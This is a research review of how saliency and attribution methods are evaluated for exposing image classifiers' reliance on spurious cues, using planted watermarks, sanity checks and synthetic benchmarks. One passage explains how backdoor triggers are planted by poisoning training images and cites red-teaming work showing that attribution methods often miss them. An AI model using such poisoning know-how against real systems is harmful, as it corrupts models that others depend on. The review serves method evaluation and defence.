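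| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean images from other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean images from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier almost always recognised a network that relied on the cue, even from the map of an image that contained neither the cue nor its associated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the cue in these maps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about reliance that people cannot perceive.

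This does not contradict the user study, because a developer cannot act on information they cannot see. A developer also could not easily build the second classifier, because it was trained on 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by their reliance on a particular cue.

The second classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the cue. The researchers adjusted training to make the reliant networks depend on the cue as much as possible, so these networks may have learned the shapes less thoroughly. That would affect their maps for every image and could explain the perfect scores on unrelated classes. A more relevant test for discovery would be to train the second classifier on networks that rely on a square and then test whether it recognises networks that rely on a stripe.

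### Planted cues in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) returned to medical images and tested methods missing from the 2022 study. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom edge in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so the networks seemed to perform better as the cue became more common, and accuracy could not reveal that they relied on it.

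Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the cue's pixels that are among the map's highest-scoring 10%, so a random map gets about 0.1. They also measured the correlation between an image's maps with and without the cue, which should be low if the network relies on the cue. They computed both measures only on images where adding the cue changed the prediction.

A version of SHAP that scores patches of pixels did best among the methods for ordinary networks. It was excellent at finding the tag, which fits easily inside a patch, but did poorly on the bright lines. Attri-Net, a network that first draws an attribution map and then classifies the image from that map alone, had the most balanced results and was the only method to highlight the lines in a way people could interpret. Guided Backprop had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images contained the cue,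 which agrees with the earlier evidence that its maps depend little on the network.

The comparison with networks trained without the cue is flawed. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero for these networks, but they score only images where the cue changes the prediction. If a dark area hides part of the heart and changes such a network's prediction, a correct map may well highlight that area. Some of the sensitivity counted against Guided Backprop at 0% could therefore be correct attribution.

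Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding reliance on spurious cues. But their measures use the cue's known location, so they do not test whether a person could find an unknown cue by looking at the maps. Sun and colleagues call experiments with human participants the ultimate test and leave them for later work.

### From a highlighted place to a named cue

Even a perfect map shows only where a cue is. If it highlights a dog's background, the developer still has to guess whether the network used the scene, the colours or the blur. Sixt and colleagues built this difficulty into their study, which used rendered animals made of blocks. Two species differed in the position of their legs, but the network also relied on the animals' colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the animal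 does not show which of them the network used.

In one study, 240 participants in three conditions judged whether each of five features mattered to the network. No condition used ordinary attribution maps, but one highlighted regions that matched automatically discovered concepts. Participants in that condition were correct only 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently.

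Participants gave 81% correct answers when shown a plain grid of images sorted by the network's output, and 85% when shown counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the prediction. This difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour cue (82% against 59%), but they also changed the background slightly, which led some participants to think the background mattered.

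These results, from people who saw only images and predictions, set a baseline that an attribution method should beat. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, *Two4Two* (2021) found that 43% identified a planted colour cue and 47% a rotation cue from example images alone. In both studies, the researchers named the possible features in their questions. People who had to come up with the features themselves would probably do worse.

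Another control is to show people a map that contains no information about the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, does this in a study with 1,150 participants, using a map of visually prominent areas computed without the classifier. Such a control would show whether the one-point difference with SmoothGrad came from information about the network or from drawing attention to the picture.

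Recent user studies often don't test whether explanations reveal a cue the user does not know about. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 people to rate written reports on how well they reflected the presence or absence of gender bias in a classifier, so the participants already knew what to look for. A systematic review of studies with clinicians, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, lists understandability, trust, decision-making, actionability and preference as outcomes, but a method could do well on all five without helping anyone find such a cue.

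Noticing an irrelevant highlight may not be enough either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but didn't help the clinicians recover that accuracy. A developer whose job is to look for faults might react differently from a clinician diagnosing patients.

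Other methods are designed to name the cue directly. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks concepts by their importance to a model that handles images and text. When the researchers asked the model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts. It responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness. Nobody had planted this cue, so there is no ground truth to confirm the finding. A tester could check it by removing the wires from the X-rays and seeing whether the model's answers change.

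## Whether a highlighted edit reflects the model or the picture

An attribution map may highlight a watermark because the network relies on it, or only because the watermark is bright and has sharp edges. In a prominent example, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a copyright tag in LRP maps of PASCAL VOC's horse photographs, then found that the tag was specific to those photographs. Many people concluded that LRP shows what a network has learned. In their 2026 study of watermarks, Clark and colleagues object that no controlled study had checked whether LRP would also highlight a tag that a network does not use.

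Researchers still infer from attribution maps that a network uses the feature they highlight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds a watermark to every photograph in a set of faces and usually makes it bolder on the smiling ones. The LRP maps highlight the watermark, which the study presents as clear evidence that the network learned to use it. The network may have done so, but the bolder watermark that indicates a smile is also more conspicuous, so the maps might highlight it even if the network had not learned to use it.

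### Networks with random weights or labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random ones, block by block, from the output back to the input.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while Guided Backprop's stayed the same on every network and image collection. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the original ones. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers became random. The map still marked the same places, but the signs showing whether they counted for or against the class no longer matched those in the original map.

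In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training images. On pictures of handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop still highlighted the digit, and a person could have mistaken the maps for sensible explanations.

One reason a highlighted edit can reflect the picture rather than the model is that Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values. The digits are white on black, so with a black baseline the background scores zero and the digit's shape appears even if the gradients are random.

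Convolution offers another reason. Consider a network that slides one filter with weights $w_{kl}$ across a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues give the gradient of the output $\ell$ as

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

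In an evenly coloured area, the filter responds the same way everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs switch on or off and the gradient changes. The map therefore traces edges for almost any filter, including a random one. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influenced these results. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained one does, and the maps for both networks could be correct. They therefore built each picture from two small photographs, one from each of two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backprop's maps for this network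 highlighted the espresso, while its maps for a random network highlighted both objects.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that Guided Backprop passes the test after all, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They support this with example maps rather than scores. Their evidence also appears to conflict with Yang and Kim's finding that Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed as a pasted dog became less useful to the network. The two-object design is still an improvement, because both objects are visible and only the network's task determines which one matters.

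### A patch that never changes

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the top-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10-pixel square of random noise. Because the square never varied, it carried no information about the label. A network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for one trained on ordinary images.

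Most of the methods Kim and colleagues compared, including Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, still gave the square a non-trivial amount of attribution. The two exceptions were DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image, and their new method, RectGrad.

They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, but a gradient measures how the logits would change if the square changed. The square never changed during training, so the network had no reason to become insensitive to changes there. Its filters also respond to texture anywhere in the image. Changing the noise in the square might therefore change the logits, in which case a non-zero gradient would be correct. A tester could check this by replacing the square with different noise and comparing the logits.

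### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues compared networks that had different reasons to respond to the same watermark. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- **Predictive watermarks:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark.
- **Random watermarks:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have one.
- **No watermarks.**

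The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with text at the top of the picture. For each version, Clark and colleagues trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured how well the networks told dogs from cats by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training images | Tested with predictive watermarks | Tested with random watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
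|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive watermarks | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Random watermarks | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row lose 13 points when the watermark stops indicating the class, so they rely on it. Those in the second row perform about equally well on all three test sets, so they have learned not to be misled by it.

Clark and colleagues then made a marked and an unmarked copy of every test photograph and computed maps for both. They used Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε stays close to the basic splitting rule, while LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they added the raw image and a Laplace filter, neither of which involves a network. The filter highlights edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

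Before giving the results, the paper sets out five hypotheses about what drives attribution to the watermark:

| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Much more attribution in networks trained with predictive watermarks, on marked and unmarked images alike |
| Suppression | Much more attribution after training with random watermarks than without any, because the network uses the watermark to correct the pixels underneath |
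| Outliers | High attribution only on marked images in networks that never saw a watermark in training |
| Salience | High attribution on marked images in every network |
| Null | None of these, or a mixture |

Under the informativeness hypothesis, the watermark's spot should also receive high attribution in unmarked images, because its position is fixed and the watermark's absence there is evidence for "cat".

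### What the maps highlighted

The next table gives the relative importance of the watermark's pixels on marked images, averaged over cats and dogs (a random map would get 1).

| Method | Predictive watermarks | Random watermarks | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
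| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Raw image (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On unmarked images, the same pixels always scored between about 1.0 and 1.2. Every method therefore highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, but only when it was visible. For networks trained with random watermarks, four of the five methods gave almost the same value as the edge filter.

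Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explains:

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Predictive or random watermarks in training | Random or no watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| GradientSHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

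They conclude that attribution depends mainly on salience and that the maps are largely independent of the network. Watermarks at random positions gave similar results.

The figures of 45 to 67% do not show a fault on their own, since a correct method could also give the watermark more attribution when it is present. The 2 to 3% figure is more damaging, though it is low partly because the calculation includes unmarked images, on which the training made little difference. On marked images alone, attribution to the watermark was 7 to 19% higher in networks that relied on it. That difference is visible in averages over many images, but a developer with a single map and no second network for comparison could not use it.

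The last column of the table weakens the claim that the maps are independent of the network. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most attribution, as the outlier hypothesis predicts, and for Deconvolution this difference in training explains a third of the variation. The paper says at one point that the results rule out informativeness, suppression and outliers, but later says informativeness and outliers may also contribute.

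Some of the attribution to the watermark in the networks trained without watermarks may be correct. Their performance falls from 89.8% to 87.1% when watermarks appear at random, and to 84.7% when most of them are on dogs. The watermark therefore changes these networks' outputs, apparently towards "cat", although they never learned to use it. The networks trained with random watermarks are a better comparison because their performance hardly changes.

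### Storing the picture the other way round

A watermark has both bright pixels and sharp edges. To find out which matters more, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks performed just as well. The absolute values of the edge filter's output did not change either.

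GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's pixels less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible difference. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave those pixels more attribution when the watermark was present.

This reversal follows largely from the methods' formulas. Suppose a linear network gives a watermark pixel the weight $g$, and the pixel's brightness is 0.9. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of $0.9g$. After the inversion, the stored value is 0.1, and a network that computes the same function has the weight $-g$, so the score is $-0.1g$. The score's magnitude is one-ninth as large, although neither the picture nor the prediction has changed. The baseline is an array of zeros in both cases, but it represents a black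 image before the inversion and a white one after it.

GradientSHAP has the same factor, since Clark and colleagues also used a baseline of zero for it. Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP-ε equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without additive constants. The three methods that reversed are therefore the three closest to the gradient times the input. This explanation is incomplete, because LRP-αβ also uses the pixel values when it splits the scores but did not reverse.

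The inversion also shows that "salience" is an imprecise name for this effect. The watermark was just as conspicuous to a person after the inversion, but three methods gave it less attribution. Their attributions mainly tracked the size of the stored numbers, as Clark and colleagues also infer. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ seemed to respond to edges and other visible structure. This difference matters in practice because a developer can change the baseline of Integrated Gradients but has no similar setting to stop Deconvolution from marking edges.

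### Darker animals and brighter vehicles

The lightness study used a cue that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted the lightness values in each photograph to follow a dark, medium or bright distribution, with averages of about one third, one half and two thirds.

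In the predictive version, half the animals were dark and half the vehicles were bright. In the random version, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter was bright. All the other photographs, including every photograph in a third version, had medium lightness. Networks trained on the predictive version scored 96.8% on similar test images but 64.3% when lightness no longer indicated the class. They relied on lightness far more than the first group of networks relied on the watermark.

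Darkness and brightness were equally informative in the predictive version, so a correct map should attribute more to the lightness values in dark and bright photographs than in medium ones. Only Deconvolution did this. It also showed no visible difference between dark, medium and bright photographs for networks trained on data where lightness was uninformative. With the other four methods, attribution to lightness rose in bright photographs and fell in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained.

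Multiplying by the input again explains part of this result. With the same gradient, multiplying by lightness would give a bright photograph twice the lightness score of a dark one. Deconvolution does not multiply by the input, and its success shows that a map can contain information about what the network learned even when pixel values dominate the other methods' maps.

### How far the conclusion reaches

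The cats and dogs remained informative in all the watermark experiments, so a correct map might give the watermark only moderate attribution. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may have received at least as much attribution as the watermark. They reply that fully controlled studies already exist. For example, in their earlier benchmark with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, they found that popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge filters.

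Each study used one small convolutional network and the methods' default settings. Clark and colleagues defend both choices on the grounds that they match the 2019 study of horse photographs, and that a developer with a real classifier has no ground truth for tuning the settings. They add that better results with another network would help little without a theory of when to expect them. This is a fair defence of the practical conclusion, but it does not show that the results hold for larger networks or transformers.

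LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and plain Gradient were not among the methods. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests most clearly, and neither multiplies its scores by pixel values. GradientSHAP is the only method that both Clark and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested. Clark and colleagues used a single baseline of zero, which makes GradientSHAP behave much like Integrated Gradients, and the two methods gave nearly identical results. Zhou and colleagues drew baselines from their photographs instead.

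Taking absolute values may also have discarded useful information. In the 2018 tests, the signs of Integrated Gradients scores changed as soon as the last layers were randomized, while the highlighted locations stayed the same. The 2026 study of faces includes a photograph of someone who is not smiling but has a bold watermark, and the LRP map marks the watermark as evidence against "not smiling". Brightness alone would not produce that sign consistently. Averaging signed scores over the watermarked photographs of cats and dogs would show whether networks that learned "watermark means dog" differ from the others more clearly than they do in absolute scores.

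No published reply to the study seems to have appeared by October 2026. In their code repository, Clark and colleagues describe the paper as under review.

### Control models

A high attribution share for a conspicuous edit is therefore weak evidence for a method. The tester should also compute attribution maps on the same images for a control model that does not use the edit. The false-alarm measure of 2022 used normal networks as controls.

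The cat and dog results show how much a control can change the interpretation of attribution scores. The watermark covers 12% of the image. In networks that relied on the watermark, Integrated Gradients placed about 22% of its attribution there, 10 points more than a random map would. In the control networks, which were trained with random watermarks, the share was about 20%, so only 2 of those 10 points are specific to networks that rely on the watermark. Across the five methods, 68% to 80% of the excess over a random map also appears in the control.

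Zhou and colleagues' experiments have no such control. GradientSHAP placed 82% of its attribution in the watermark's rectangle, but nobody knows how much it would place there for a network that ignores watermarks. Some of their other results suggest that salience isn't the whole explanation. The share GradientSHAP gave to watermarks rose during training and fell as the birds became more informative, although the watermarks looked the same throughout. The watermark on Hinns and Martens' zebras stood out in the maps only once about 15% of the training zebras had one.

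A tester could build a control for the bird photographs by keeping the original species labels and adding watermarks to a random half of the photographs of each species. The tester would then need to check that adding a watermark barely changes the network's logits, since the network might still use the watermark to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath. An untrained network is easier to obtain but harder to interpret, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld gave.

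Another design uses two networks as controls for each other. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both were 99% accurate, and in the example maps each network's attribution fell on the object it had to classify. A tester could do the same with photographs that contain both a watermark and a dimmed centre, placed independently, by training one network on each cue. A method that only highlights bright pixels would mark the watermark equally for both networks.

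Clark and colleagues also ask for benchmarks whose planted features blend into the image. They warn that artificial lesions that stand out from the tissue in medical scans can inflate a method's score, and that real brain lesions often stand out too. A faint edit reduces this problem, but the tester must then confirm that the network has learned to use it.

A developer can often correct a false alarm about a timestamp easily, by removing the timestamp and running the network again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using attribution maps this way, to help with triage, debugging and first audits. A method that favours bright or sharp-edged structures causes more trouble when the network relies on something faint, because the map highlights the conspicuous parts of the image and gives the developer no reason to test the faint one.

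## Other ways to obtain ground truth and whether results carry over

Benchmark designers who make their own images know which parts predict the label. But an attribution map describes the model, so this knowledge provides good ground truth only if the designers can show that the model uses those parts. They can also know which parts affect the model's output, because they built the model or measured how it responds.

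For the edited photographs of Zhou and colleagues, the accuracy ceiling proves that the network uses something in the edited region, but it doesn't show which pixels. Other benchmarks have weaker or stronger evidence about the model.

### Drawn shapes, rendered scenes and triggers

Domeniconi and colleagues draw shapes from six classes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Colour, size, rotation and position vary at random, and every class has the same mix of backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues assume that a correct attribution map covers only the shape, because four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds.

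The accuracy supports only part of this assumption. A network that ignored the shapes would be correct about one time in six, so the networks must use them. But to tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to use the inside of the circle, which is only background when the circle is empty. If the ground truth marks only the outline, a correct attribution map could score lower for marking the inside.

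Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes to check measures that need no ground truth. They scored ten attribution methods with the answer key and with each measure, then compared the results. Average Drop agreed least with the answer key. ROAD, which compares the loss of confidence when the most and the least important pixels disappear first, agreed better. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed best:

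$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}} + \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{1-A}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C$ is the correlation between a map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first, and $A$ measures how much of the image the map highlights. The harmonic mean is low if any of the three parts is low. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every score in one map to the power of 1/8, which made the map much more diffuse. ROAD stayed at 0.71 because it depends only on how the map ranks the pixels, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

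CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses rendered scenes with 3 to 10 objects of different colours, sizes and materials. A network answers a question about the scene, and the rendering program supplies the outline of every object. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, replaced the questions with the task of deciding from the image alone whether metal or rubber objects dominate the scene. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 91.5% accuracy. The share of attribution placed on the objects was 16.2% for Gradient, 16.9% for SmoothGrad, 15.1% for Integrated Gradients and 15.4% for a random map.

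These methods therefore did no better than chance, or only slightly better. The maps may be wrong, or the network may use shadows or other traces outside the objects' outlines. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because the renderer provides the objects' locations but not which parts of the image the network uses.

Planted triggers give more direct evidence about the model. An attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, so that the network later assigns any image with the patch to that class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers of several kinds and tested 16 attribution methods. The methods often failed to identify the triggers, even on images that contained them.

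A tester can use the spurious score to confirm that the network relies on a trigger. But a successful trigger overrides everything else in the image, whereas many real cues only make a class somewhat more likely. A method that finds triggers may still miss those weaker cues.

### Removing a part and measuring the change

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, derives its ground truth from the model's behavior. A program renders cartoon birds from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Each part has several variants, and each of the 50 classes is a different combination of variants. The tester removes one part, revealing the background behind it, and records how much the network's output changes. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered birds resemble images the network was trained on.

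The resulting ground truth is valid even for a network that makes mistakes, because it is based on the network's own behaviour. However, redundant cues appear unimportant, as when the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird. Every pixel of a part also receives the same importance, although the network may use only a small area, such as the tip of the beak.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* turns the birds into white silhouettes on black and applies the same procedure to a ResNet-50. It compares six methods, including two not covered earlier in this report. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding patches, and RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. The similarity score in the table takes the smaller of the map's value and the true importance at each pixel, then sums over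 all pixels. A perfect map gets 1. The second score is an area under the ROC curve, where a random map gets 0.5.

| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |

LIME scores best on one measure and worst on the other. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into patches, and the segmentation program can separate a white bird from a black background without using the network. Their high areas under the curve therefore show that they found the bird, but not that they found the parts that mattered.

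Scores also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity has an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43. For scores between 0 and 1 with that average, the standard deviation can be at most 0.49, so most of the maps must have matched the answer key either almost completely or hardly at all.

The choice of intervention can also determine which method scores highest. The same framework includes a test on numerical data, in which the tester lowers one input by a hundredth of its range and records the change in the output. Gradient had a similarity of 0.98 and Integrated Gradients 0.64. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, so Gradient almost reproduces the recorded changes by definition. If the tester had set each input to zero instead, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero might have scored higher than Gradient.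 Measuring the model's responses removes doubt about what the network has learned, but the tester still has to decide which change counts as removing a feature.

### Image cells that cannot affect the output

An older test, the Grid Pointing Game, arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid. The tester computes an attribution map for one class and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 25%. Rao, Böhle and Schiele object in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the network processes the whole grid at once. If two cells contain dogs of different breeds, the second dog can raise the logit for the first dog's breed, so a map that marks both may be correct.

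The DiFull test passes each of four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classification layers. When one photograph's logit is explained, the other three cannot affect it, so any attribution to them is an error, whatever the network has learned. One of the three belongs to the same class as the photograph being explained, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it.

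The methods' formulas largely determine how they do on this test. The derivative of the logit with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so Gradient cannot fail. Grad-CAM can, because it weights each feature map by a gradient averaged over the whole grid. Suppose a feature map has one value per cell:

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog being explained | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
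| Second photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disconnected dog | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both dogs the same score, although only the first affected the logit.

Rao and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, with 2,000 attribution maps per method in each setting. Differences between some methods practically disappeared when they applied all methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last convolutional layer, so it has to explain only the layers after it, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. Grad-CAM can therefore appear better than other methods because its task is easier.

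DiFull does not test whether a map identifies the pixels that matter within the connected photograph. A map that marks the sky above the dog and leaves the dog blank gets a perfect score. The separated connections are also unlike those of an ordinary network, so Rao and colleagues offer a second version, DiPart, in which neighbouring photographs can have some influence.

### Networks with hand-set weights

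A trained network may ignore planted features, so AttributionLab, by Zhang and colleagues, sets the network's weights by hand to match the designed data. XAI-Units, by Lee and colleagues, includes hand-built networks for numerical data, each of which isolates one behaviour that attribution methods may handle badly. In one test, an input of zero is important evidence, as a heart rate of zero would be. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero misses this evidence, just as it misses black pixels when the baseline is black.

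Knowing every weight still does not always settle the correct answer. Another of the tests uses inputs that add the same amount to every class's logit. A simple example with two classes is

$$z_1 = 2a + c, \qquad z_2 = -a + c$$

The softmax depends only on the difference $z_1 - z_2 = 3a$, so $c$ has no effect on the probabilities, and Lee and colleagues count attribution to it as an error. This is right for a map of the probability, but raising $c$ by 1 raises the logit $z_1$ by 1, so a correct map of the logit should mark $c$.

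Hand-built networks are most useful for finding faults in a method's formula or code. Lee and colleagues report that their tests revealed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. But tests on such simple networks provide little evidence of how a method performs on networks with millions of learned weights.

For images, XAI-Units uses trained networks and again takes its ground truth from how the data were made. It places geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and treats the object as the correct region. In one version, every object appears equally often on every background. In another, some objects appear more often on certain backgrounds, so a network could use the background, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points.

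The designs differ in what the tester knows on each side:

| Design | What predicts the label | What affects the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes on busy backgrounds | The shape | Something in or around the shape, inferred from accuracy |
| Rendered scenes | The objects | Assumed to be the objects |
| Edited photographs with random labels | The edited region | Something in that region, inferred from accuracy |
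| Planted triggers | The trigger | The trigger, confirmed by adding it |
| Birds made of parts | The combination of parts | The measured effect of removing each part |
| Disconnected grids | Not known exactly | Certainly not the other cells |
| Hand-built networks | Known by design | The whole computation |

### Whether the designs rank methods alike

If these benchmarks measured the same quality, they should rank attribution methods in a similar order. This is hard to check because most studies use different methods, networks and scores. Katakam offers a small comparison in which the methods and scores stay the same and the images change. Besides the rendered scenes, it uses tasks from XAI-TRIS, with a shape of 4 pixels in an image of 8 by 8. The table gives the attribution share:

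| Images | Random map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added at a fixed place | 6% | 30% | 23% | 37% | 10% |
| Shape multiplied into the background | 6% | 17% | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Shape at a random place and rotation | 6% | 35% | 34% | 78% | 10% |
| Rendered scenes | 15% | 16% | 17% | 15% | 15% |

The best method on one task can fail on another, even when the synthetic images are closely related. Integrated Gradients is far ahead when the shape moves, but no better than a random map when the shape is multiplied into the background. According to Katakam, it fails there because multiplication makes the gradient at each shape pixel depend on the random background. The networks also differ, and the one for the small images has only 234 parameters, but that cannot explain the changes within the first three rows.

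The evidence about scoring measures is more consistent. Domeniconi and colleagues repeated their comparison on FunnyBirds, using a score that combines the measured effects of removing parts with two other tests. Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth, as it had on the drawn shapes, even though the two ground truths are quite different. ROAD and ARCC did about equally well.

A weakness with a known cause is also more likely to carry over than a ranking. Grad-CAM's maps had only 3 by 3 cells on Katakam's small images and 2 by 2 on the rendered scenes, too few to locate the objects. Low resolution also limits Grad-CAM on small edits in photographs. By contrast, nobody has identified a single cause for GradientSHAP's lead on the edited bird photographs, so there is less reason to expect that lead elsewhere.

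### Ordinary photographs and other architectures

Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how well rankings of attribution methods carry over between networks. They ranked the methods by how often an attribution map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box. The rank correlation between two networks, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.35 over all pairs of eight networks (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with linear attention.

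Part of this disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences decided their order. Even rankings from two tests of the same network on different photographs might not correlate perfectly. A tester could measure this noise by splitting the photographs in half and comparing the rankings from each half.

Some changes are too large to be noise. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on the standard transformer ViT-B/16, where a random point would score about 0.61. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the low score to its formula, which divides by a quantity that can approach zero when every image patch exchanges information with every other. Grad-CAM++ remained stable on transformers that limit this exchange, such as Swin.

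Grad-CAM gives similar results with more exact outlines of the objects. It placed 58% of its attribution on the object for ResNet-50 and 27% for EfficientViT-B2, compared with 18% for random attribution. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, placed 57% on the object for EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's low score for EfficientViT-B2 is therefore probably not only due to the network ignoring the object, although VarGrad might favour objects because of their texture.

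The outlines show where the object is, but the network may use other parts of the image. Suppose one network recognises boats by their shape and another by the water around them. A faithful method would score well on the first and badly on the second, while a method that always marks the main object would score well on both. The ranking would change although neither method had become more or less faithful. The correlation of 0.35 is therefore good evidence that localisation rankings don't carry over, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. Tests with FunnyBirds could address this, but Nishankar and colleagues leave them to future work.

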